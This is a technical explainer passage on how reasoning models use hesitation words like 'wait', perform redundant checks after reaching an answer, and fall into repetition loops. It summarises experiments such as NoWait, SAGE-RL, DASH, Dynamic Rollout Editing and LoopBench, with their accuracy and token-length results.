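Traces with more hesitation tend to end in wrong answers. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to begin a new paragraph with a given word. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "wait" was 15.4% in traces that ended correctly and 25.8% in traces that didn't. For "therefore", it was 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in incorrect ones. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that mid-trace changes of direction are rare and are generally associated with lower accuracy.

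Difficulty explains at least part of this, as it does with length: *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found more hesitation on harder datasets. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the question fixed. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with self-reflection to those without. For nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate, roughly what one would expect if reflection made no difference. Their keyword list included phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" but left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, so the result is about reflection in general, not "wait" in particular.

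Even when we compare attempts at the same question, a word that helps the model correct mistakes can look harmful. Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times. In 60 attempts it makes no mistakes and gets the right answer. In the other 40 it makes a mistake, and in 30 of those it writes "wait" and rechecks its work, finding the mistake 10 times. The traces with "wait" are right 33% of the time (10 of 30), and the traces without it are right 86% of the time (60 of 70). But without "wait" and the rechecking that came with it, the model would have got 60 answers right instead of 70.

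One way around this is to control where the mistakes are. Kou and colleagues gave a model the opening steps of a correct solution, and separately the same steps with one arithmetic error added. They then checked whether a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within the next two sentences. If $H$ is the share of flawed openings that drew such a word and $F$ the share of sound ones that did, two standard measures from signal detection theory are

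$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the words distinguish errors from correct steps better, and a lower $c$ means that they appear more readily whether or not there is an error. Reinforcement learning on OLMo-3 raised $d'$ and lowered $c$. The hesitation words became a better alarm and also a more trigger-happy one. At least in this model they carry some information about mistakes, so they aren't pure decoration, though an alarm is useful only if the model then finds the error.

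### "Wait" before and after the jump

A "wait" that comes before the model has found the answer can lead to a correction. One that comes afterwards can only confirm the answer or spoil it. Hwang and colleagues separate the two by measuring how close the model is to the right answer at each point in the trace. They cut a finished trace at successive places, prompt the model to answer from what it has written so far, and record the probability that it gives to the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, this is the product of the probabilities of the digits, each conditional on the ones before it:

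$$P(a)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(d_t\mid d_{<t})$$

The probability often rises in a single jump, defined as the point where the average of the next four measurements exceeds the average of the previous four by the most. A "wait" before the jump is a *rethink* "wait", and one after it is a *recall* "wait". In the invented trace about multiples of 7, the jump would probably come at "13 − 7 = 6", so the "wait" in the next paragraph would be a recall "wait" and the start of redundant checking.

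R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B are both built on Qwen2.5-32B, but the first learned from about 800,000 examples and the second from only about 1,000 traces. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits" as the R1 model and a similar number of recall "waits". But a rethink "wait" in the R1 model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in the answer's probability. If each trace has one such jump, writing 1.5 times as many "waits" would by itself make each one about a third less likely to precede it, which explains only part of the fourfold difference. It seems that a thousand traces taught the s1.1 model to write "wait" but were too few to teach it when to do so.

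The labels depend only on where a word appears, so a "wait" that changes nothing still counts as rethinking if it comes before the jump. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. Testing whether the word has any effect requires removing it.

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested NoWait, a method that needs no training. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on AIME 2025 and listed frequent words from its traces. The list contained interjections and expressions of doubt ("wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe"), words for checking ("check", "double-check", "verify", "again"), words that introduce a contrast or another option ("but", "however", "alternatively", "alternative", "another", "other"), and the words "now" and "any".

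They then searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, and removed accidental matches such as "Ohio" by hand. Before the model chooses each token, the program gives the banned tokens a large negative score, so the model almost certainly picks something else.

They applied the ban to QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, averaging five runs. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

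| Model | Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, NoWait | Tokens, original | Tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
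| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The traces became 13% to 31% shorter. No AIME score changed by more than about one problem, or 3.3 points on the 30-problem test. For these three models, the banned words were close to filler, at least on competition mathematics.

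The ban lowered other models' scores more. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a smaller model that answers questions about images, wrote about half as much and lost an average of 3.4 points across four tests, with a loss of 7.3 points on the hardest. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the words in a way that models trained by reinforcement learning do not. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, while the Qwen3 model whose scores stayed stable had 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

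Banning the words doesn't stop the model from checking its work. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B originally worked through essentially the same algebra five times. Under NoWait it still rejected a false root and substituted its solution into both equations, but only once each. The ban also catches ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any", so accuracy can drop because the writing becomes awkward. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) objects that NoWait can disrupt a model's normal reasoning, and instead uses words like "wait" as cues to test whether the trace already contains enough to answer.

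*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) controls for this disruption. It compares banning a longer list of hesitation words, which even includes "I" and "we", with banning random words and banning other words of similar frequency. Banning the hesitation list raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 21.6% to 23.4% but lowered its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 89.5%. Banning the frequency-matched words gave lower scores than banning the hesitation list, both on these tests (20.5% and 88.4%) and on two general reasoning tests. Hesitation words therefore seem more dispensable than other common words. The smaller 1.5B model did worse with the hesitation list banned, falling from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME.

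The 4,096-token cap makes the AIME results harder to interpret. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes around 13,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025 when the limit allows, so the cap must cut off many attempts. Banning words that prolong a trace could raise accuracy just by letting more attempts finish.

Hwang and colleagues got a less favorable result when they banned the five words most associated with wrong answers in each model. Average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. The QwQ-32B result doesn't necessarily contradict NoWait, which left that model's accuracy about where it was. The five words banned for QwQ-32B were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", and banning words as common as "the" and "if" causes problems that have little to do with hesitation. The list for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B included "wait", "alternatively"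 and "but", along with "in" and "if", so its loss of 3.7 points is somewhat better evidence that hesitation words matter.

### Removing the features behind the words

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, intervened inside the network. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same network after fine-tuning on R1's traces. Each of its 28 layers contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that takes a list of numbers $x$ representing the text so far and returns another list. Fine-tuning changes what these blocks compute. The researchers put the original blocks back and trained a small network called a transcoder adapter, $T$, to run beside each one and supply the difference:

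$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$$

The adapter consists of 8,192 features per layer. Each feature $i$ has an activation $a_i$, which is zero unless the input matches the pattern $w_i$ that the feature responds to, and it adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the output in proportion:

$$a_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad T(x)=\sum_i a_i v_i+b$$

A penalty during training keeps almost all features at zero on any given token. This makes a feature easier to interpret, because researchers can read the passages that activate it and see which words its vector makes more likely.

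Of about 229,000 features, 4,812 had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. Hu and colleagues call these hesitation output features. Another 811 features responded mainly to fixed positions in the formatting around the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. These template features help activate the hesitation features.

Removing the hesitation features cut "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. Removing the template features as well cut it to 0.5 and shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, so a typical response went from roughly 43 "waits" to about two. Accuracy was unchanged on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%, or about two problems. Suppressing the same features in the fine-tuned model itself, rather than in the version with adapters,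 also shortened responses but lowered accuracy slightly more.

The reverse experiment started with all the adapter features removed. In that state, the model rarely produced hesitation words and wrote about 1,200 tokens. Adding back only the template features produced 0.2 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, and adding back only the hesitation features produced 1.5. Adding back both produced 8.2, more than the full adapter did.

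In one trace, a model solving an AIME problem about number bases had correctly written that the two bases were 21 and 49 and their sum was 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait". The researchers traced what had raised that token's probability and found hesitation and template features, but no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no adapter features for verifying or expressing doubt, so this "wait" looks like a habit. However, the tracing covers only what fine-tuning added to the MLPs. The hesitation features draw mostly on representations that the base model already had, and those could include a signal that something is wrong.

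These results all come from one distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and they depend heavily on which features are turned off. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used a related method on the same model but suppressed the most active features, regardless of their function. The model's traces became longer, with more signs of self-reflection and less information.

### Adding hesitation

Other experiments add hesitation and find that accuracy improves. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do well partly because their traces resemble a conversation among people who disagree. They had another language model label traces for 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's on the same problems to show question-and-answer exchanges, and 21 points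 more likely to show shifts in perspective.

They also tested for a causal effect by amplifying an internal feature of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled model, while it wrote. The feature is linked to expressions of surprise or realization in conversation. Accuracy on a mathematics task rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, according to The Decoder, in *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*. The model also checked intermediate results more often and caught more of its own mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but amplifying the feature changed several behaviors at once. The gain may have come from the extra checking, with the expressions of surprise as a by-product.

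Kim and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and format increased conversational behavior, including self-questioning, in base models. That seems to conflict with the near absence of "wait" in the runs that Kou and colleagues studied, several of which also began from Qwen2.5 models. Both findings could be right, because a model can question itself without using the word. The methods also differed, as Kou and colleagues counted a word while Kim and colleagues relied on a language model's judgment. Kou and colleagues found that labels from such judges can show the opposite trend from human labels in how often models revise their work.

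A simpler way to add hesitation is to write it into the trace. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then used a method they call budget forcing. When the model would end its trace, the program instead appends "Wait" and lets it continue. The model often rechecks its answer and sometimes corrects it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30.

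Appending "Wait" doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that appending it a fourth time raised accuracy and a fifth time lowered it. The paper attributes most of the apparent relationship between length and accuracy to cutting traces short, which lowers accuracy. Budget forcing also gives the model both a hesitation word and more room to reason, so an improvement could come from either.

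### What would reconcile the results

The experimental results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments add or remove "wait" in different situations. A model that writes 43 "waits" in a response can probably do without most of them with little loss of accuracy, while one that is about to stop with the wrong answer may benefit from another. Hwang and colleagues suggest that budget forcing works by adding rethink "waits" until one precedes a jump, though they did not test this. Removing "waits" also tends to reduce accuracy more on harder problems, where a first attempt is more likely to need correcting.

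A direct test would intervene on one "wait" at a time. Researchers could stop recorded traces just before a "wait" and have the model continue each one many times, both with the word and with it banned at that point only. They would use the same token cap for both, ban an equally common word as a control, and record whether each continuation goes back over earlier steps and whether its answer is right. They would then compare the results for "waits" before and after the jump.

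If banning "wait" lowers accuracy before the jump but not after it, the removal and addition experiments are both right and have mostly measured different occurrences of the word. If the ban makes no difference in either place and the model still rechecks its steps, the word is filler, and the gains that Kim and colleagues found came from the rechecking. The answer could also differ between models, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B use "wait" with very different success.

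## Repeated checking and loops

Banning "wait" doesn't necessarily stop a model from rechecking its work. A redundant check verifies the same result again, usually in new words or by another method, while a loop repeats the same text. RLVR generally doesn't penalize redundant checks, because the trace usually still ends in the right answer. It penalizes a loop that runs to the token cap, but only if another rollout for the same question succeeds.

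### How much of a trace comes after the answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measure redundant checking with the Ratio of the First Correct Step (RFCS). They split a trace into steps at its line breaks and find the first step that contains the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{RFCS}=\frac{\text{position of the first step with the correct answer}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

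An RFCS of 1 means that the answer first appears in the last step. In one of the paper's traces, the model reaches the answer after 500 tokens and then writes another 452. Measured in tokens, the answer comes 500/952, or 53%, of the way through. RFCS counts steps, so it matches this figure only if the steps are about equally long. If the trace had 20 equal steps, the answer would first appear in the 11th, giving an RFCS of 11/20 = 0.55.

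The RFCS was below 1 for more than half of the correct MATH-500 responses from each of three models: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR (the same model after further reinforcement learning) and Qwen3-8B. DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so neither extra training nor greater ability had stopped responses from continuing after the answer. A single closing line after the answer is enough to bring the ratio below 1, though, so a response can fall below 1 without any repeated checking.

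### Do models register that they have finished?

Huang and colleagues argue that models already "implicitly know" when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides this. Their evidence comes from TSearch, a procedure that follows several versions of a trace at once and scores each by the average log-probability of its tokens so far:

$$\Phi(y_{\le k})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

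At each step, TSearch with a width of $m$ extends each of its $m$ partial traces with the $2m$ most likely next tokens and keeps the $m$ best-scoring candidates. When a candidate ends with the marker that closes the reasoning, the search accepts it and the model writes its answer.

On 100 questions from MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 84% right with ordinary sampling and wrote 3,419 tokens on average. TSearch with a width of 4, ranking candidates by their average score, got 92% right with 2,609 tokens. When the search ranked candidates only by the probability of their newest token, length fell to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. When the closing marker appeared, it consistently ranked first among the candidates by average score, but by newest-token score it ranked lower as the search widened. Ordinary sampling uses only next-token probabilities, so it can easily continue past the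 point where a good short trace would end.

These results show that the model gives high probability to short, complete solutions that sampling often misses, but not that it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The eight-point gain in accuracy amounts to eight questions out of 100, and some of it may come from the extra computation of comparing candidates. That computation alone doesn't explain the shorter traces. Standard beam search, which also compares several candidates but can discard a finished one, averaged 4,472 tokens on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, against 2,972 for TSearch.

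### SAGE-RL

Searching token by token takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues developed SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), which extends the candidates by a whole reasoning step at a time. SAGE-RL uses this search during training. For each question, two of the eight rollouts come from SAGE and the other six from ordinary sampling. The reward and the loss formula stay the same.

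SAGE's rollouts tend to be shorter and more often right, so they earn positive advantages more often, and training makes traces like them more likely. GRPO's bias toward short right answers probably helps. SAGE-GRPO, the version that uses GRPO, gave these results:

| Model | Test | Accuracy: original | GRPO | SAGE-GRPO | Tokens: original | GRPO | SAGE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 91.6% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 3,871 | 3,219 | 2,141 |
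| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 38.4% | 38.0% | 12,540 | 10,123 | 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 94.4% | 93.6% | 95.0% | 5,640 | 4,470 | 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 18,342 | 13,981 | 10,052 |

The share of responses with an RFCS below 1 also fell substantially, so at least some of the text saved had come after the answer. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B took 30.2 hours with SAGE-GRPO and 27.1 hours with GRPO.

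Plain GRPO also shortened the responses, probably because the training set-up allowed only about 8,200 tokens per rollout. These models already wrote very long traces, and Qwen3-8B averaged more than twice that limit on AIME 2025, so many long rollouts must have been cut off and failed. SAGE-GRPO shortened responses further under the same limit, so comparing it with GRPO is the fairer measure of what the search contributed.

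(In its account of the work, The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* credits SAGE-GRPO with cutting Qwen3-8B's AIME 2025 responses to 9,183 tokens at no cost in accuracy. In the paper, that figure belongs to the version built on GSPO, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%.)

### Credit for text after the answer

SAGE-RL reduces redundant checking but does not explain how training might produce it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to GRPO giving every token in a rollout equal credit. Let $k^*$ be the first sentence after which a program can extract the correct answer from the trace so far. The text after $k^*$ gets the same advantage as the reasoning up to it, so rewarding a correct answer also rewards that later text.

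Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. As accuracy rose, words for checking and verifying became more common both before and after $k^*$. On one AIME problem, the model early in training worked out a time of 3 hours and 24 minutes but failed to convert it to minutes. Midway through training, it gave the correct answer, 204. Late in training, it gave 204, added a block of verification and gave 204 again.

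Shared credit can produce this growth only if the text after the answer is also more common in successful rollouts, as in trait hitchhiking. Wei and colleagues found that, among rollouts for the same question, successful ones repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. The difference was already present, though slight, at the start of training. It could arise even if repetition doesn't help, since a model that settles on an answer early has more room to repeat it than one that reaches its answer late.

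Checking may also become more common because it sometimes corrects an answer. The model has no access to the reference answer, so unless it can identify which of its answers are doubtful, it will check right and wrong ones alike. Suppose it reaches 100 provisional answers, 80 of them right, and checks them all. If the checks repair 5 wrong answers and spoil 1 right one, the score rises from 80 to 84. The reward therefore favors checking, even though 79 of the 100 checks only confirmed an answer that was already right. If this explanation is correct, redundant checks are partly a byproduct of rewarding useful ones, and a good remedy has to remove the redundant checks while keeping the useful ones.

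### Segment-level credit

One way to be selective is to give different parts of a rollout different advantages. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DASH (Drift-Aware advantage SHaping). It mainly addresses "answer drift", in which a model finds the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. GRPO gives all of such a trace a negative advantage, including the part that solved the problem.

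DASH searches the trace for checkpoints, places where the model states an answer by boxing it or writing a phrase such as "the answer is 6". It then compares each checkpoint with the reference answer and divides the trace into segments that end at the checkpoints. Segments that end in a right answer get positive credit and those that end in a wrong answer get negative credit, whatever the outcome of the whole rollout.

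Two adjustments discourage the model from reasoning for too long. When several correct checkpoints occur in a row, the credit shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ with each confirmation, down to a set minimum. Within a segment that ends in a wrong answer, the penalty grows with each token, up to three times its starting value. If the correct answer is 6, a trace that gives the answers 7, 6, 6 and 13 in that order would receive the following credit, where $|A|$ is the size of the rollout's advantage.

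| Segment | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trace to "7" | $-\lvert A\rvert$ | Weakly positive |
| "7" to "6" | $-\lvert A\rvert$ | $+\lvert A\rvert$ |
| "6" to "6" | $-\lvert A\rvert$ | $+\gamma\lvert A\rvert$ |
| "6" to "13" | $-\lvert A\rvert$ | $-\lvert A\rvert$, growing to $-3\lvert A\rvert$ |

The opening segment gets slight positive credit because the trace went on to find the right answer. In a trace that never finds it, the opening gets no credit either way. DASH also changes the reward itself, giving a drifting trace partial credit that shrinks as the portion after the drift gets longer:

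$$r_{\text{drift}}=r_{\text{incorrect}}+\delta\Big(1-\frac{L_{\text{post-drift}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\Big)$$

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, and tested it on four sets of competition-level problems. Its average accuracy was 55.7% before training, 57.0% after GRPO and 57.5% after GRPO with DASH. Adding DASH to GRPO helped Phi-4-reasoning-plus more, raising its average from 45.4% to 49.5%. For Nemotron-4B, adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%, though accuracy rose 4.1 points on one test and fell 2.8 points on AIME 2025.

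The partial credit seems to matter more than the segments. Without it, Nemotron-4B's average fell to 54.6%, below both plain GRPO and the untrained model. DASH does not necessarily shorten traces, because it still rewards repeated confirmation, though less. Lee and colleagues say the trained model reasons for longer but more productively. It resolved a contradiction an average of 0.92 times per correct trace, compared with 0.47 for GRPO. DASH is therefore better suited to keeping a model from abandoning right answers than from repeatedly confirming them.

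### Dynamic Rollout Editing

Wei and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Rollout Editing (DRE), targets the confirmations by showing the model the same solution with and without the extra text and rewarding the shorter version. For each question, DRE samples four rollouts and tries to make an edited copy of each.

DRE begins at $k^*$, the sentence where the right answer first appears. The answer might be in the middle of a calculation there, so DRE tests the cut first by adding a "Final Answer" heading after the sentence and letting the model continue. If the model gives the same correct answer and closes its reasoning, DRE cuts the trace at that point. If not, DRE repeats the test at each following sentence until one passes. The model then writes a new final response from the shortened trace, and DRE keeps the edit only if that response is also correct. Otherwise it uses an unedited copy of the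 rollout. In training, DRE accepted edits for 87% of the sampled rollouts.

The four originals and four copies form a single GRPO group. A successful edit scores 1, a correct but unedited rollout scores 0, and a wrong one scores −1. Suppose three of the four originals are right and have successful edits, while the fourth is wrong and so is its copy. The eight scores have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.78, which gives these advantages:

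| Rollouts | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three edits | 1 | +1.12 |
| Three right originals | 0 | −0.16 |
| Wrong original and its copy | −1 | −1.44 |

A right answer followed by unnecessary text now gets a slightly negative advantage. The original and its edit begin with the same reasoning, so the penalty on the original would also fall on that shared beginning. DRE therefore leaves the beginning out of the original's loss and penalizes only the text after the cut.

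Clipping causes a second problem. The model would rarely have stopped at the cut, so the first tokens after it often have a low probability. As training raises that probability, the ratio $\rho$ soon passes the upper limit, and the ordinary clip sets the gradient from those tokens to zero. DRE uses a modified version, GClip, that shrinks the gradient instead. With an upper limit of 1.1 and a ratio of 2.2, the gradient falls to 1.1/2.2, or half its usual size.

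Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on three years of AIME, the GPQA Diamond science questions and a set of programming problems. The table gives averages over the five tests.

| Model | Accuracy: original | GRPO | DRE | Trace tokens: original | GRPO | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 |
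| Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 |

DRE shortened the traces by 22% to 28% with little change in accuracy, although the largest model's accuracy fell by a point. A conventional penalty on total length shortened them by 6% at most. DRE shortened traces less on programming, by 8% to 17%, perhaps because all the training problems were mathematical.

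Ablations support the credit-assignment account. When the penalty on the original trace also covered the shared beginning, the model cut more of the reasoning before the answer, and its accuracy later declined. The credit that GRPO assigns to one part of a trace evidently affects the other parts.

However, DRE removes more than redundant text. Wei and colleagues stopped training once the model's whole trace was shorter, on average, than the original model's reasoning up to $k^*$, so the reasoning before the answer must have become shorter too, even if most of the reduction came after it. Plain GRPO did not lengthen the traces of any of these three models. Wei and colleagues saw redundant checking grow as a base model learned to reason, and more training of the same kind may not increase it once a model already checks repeatedly.

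### When the text itself repeats

Loops depend heavily on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. The program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

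In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. They tested open reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025, generating 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Nearly every model also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model, looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

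OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by distillation to imitate the traces of QwQ-32B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. If reinforcement learning were the main cause of loops, the teacher should have looped more. The student also can't simply have copied the loops, because the teacher rarely produced them. Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in what the student learned. But the student is about twenty times smaller than the teacher, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

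### How imperfect learning leads to loops

Pipis and colleagues explain one cause with a simple model. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the teacher takes an easy step with probability $p$, such as restating a known fact. Otherwise it takes the hard step that makes progress. There are $n$ possible hard steps, each correct in a different, equally common situation. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Training by imitation maximizes the average log-probability of the teacher's choices:

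$$p\log q_0+\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

With probabilities that must sum to 1, this is largest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm, so

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

This is Proposition 3.1 in the paper. When $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the teacher gives the right hard step a probability of 0.70 and the easy step 0.30, so greedy decoding would make progress. The student also gives the easy step 0.30, but it spreads the remaining 0.70 over five indistinguishable hard steps, at 0.14 each. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step. If that step leads back to the same point, greedy decoding takes it again, and the model loops. With $p=0.3$, three indistinguishable hard steps are enough to make the easy step the most likely.

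With the same numbers, the student takes the easy step 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 48% at 0.5, 90% at 0.2 and always at 0. A higher temperature makes the student less likely to take the easy step, but when it takes a hard step instead, it picks the right one only one time in five. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

Researchers studied looping by training a small Transformer to find its way through a graph. Each path starts at one node and leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, each move made progress with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained network often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, below the 20% it would get by choosing a branch at random. With shorter branches,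 the right choice was easier to learn and the loops nearly disappeared. When the training examples also explored wrong branches, sampling at a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to 72%, but the paths averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

OpenThinker3-1.5B also got stuck in a loop on an AIME problem about sorting letters into pairs, restating how to form a word from a pair without getting any further. When QwQ-32B continued the trace from just before the final loop, also with greedy decoding, it made substantial progress.

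Models can also loop when no step is especially hard. In another version of the graph task, the correct strategy was to try a branch at random and start over if it failed. The network gave the five branches nearly equal probabilities, but the small differences persisted. On 80% of return visits to the junction, its first choice was the same as on the previous visit. Greedy decoding therefore kept taking the same wrong branches and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures. A reasoning model that reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake may be failing in this way. Training examples that slightly favored untried branches eliminated the greedy loops, which suggests that better traces for distillation could help.

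Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues trained a network on data in which one example in a thousand was an endless loop. The network behaved almost normally at first, but once it had started to repeat itself, the probability that it would continue rose toward 1.

### LoopBench

The easy problems in most test sets seldom cause loops, and even AIME causes few at ordinary temperatures. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. The tasks require long, exact work, such as computing square roots to hundreds of digits, solving the Tower of Hanoi or analyzing logical paradoxes, and the instructions tell the model to write out every step. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

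| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.9% | 12.0% |

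Numerical loops are about as common in base models as in reasoning models, so reasoning training probably isn't their cause. Statement loops are rare in base models and much more common in reasoning models.

Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The two sets of results agree better for statement loops alone, which become less common with size in both the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families. The totals hide this pattern in Qwen3 because numerical loops become more common with size. The results for distillation are mixed. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B produced statement loops six times as often as QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, but R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a later version of R1, produced fewer than Qwen3-8B. The quality of the teacher's traces, or how well the student learned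 them, may matter more than distillation itself.

Comparing the two Phi-4 models tests the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, because Microsoft made the "plus" version by applying it to the other model. They loop at almost the same rate, 41.9% and 41.2% in total. The reinforcement learning phase was short, so longer runs could still affect looping.

Statement loops are connected to redundant checking. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal state and found that a trace starts returning to the same few groups before it repeats any wording. "But" and "wait" become unusually frequent at this stage, as the model fails to solve the problem and keeps trying again. Repeating the same ideas can therefore lead to repeating the same text. Once that happens, the model attends increasingly to its own recent output, which makes further repetition even more likely.

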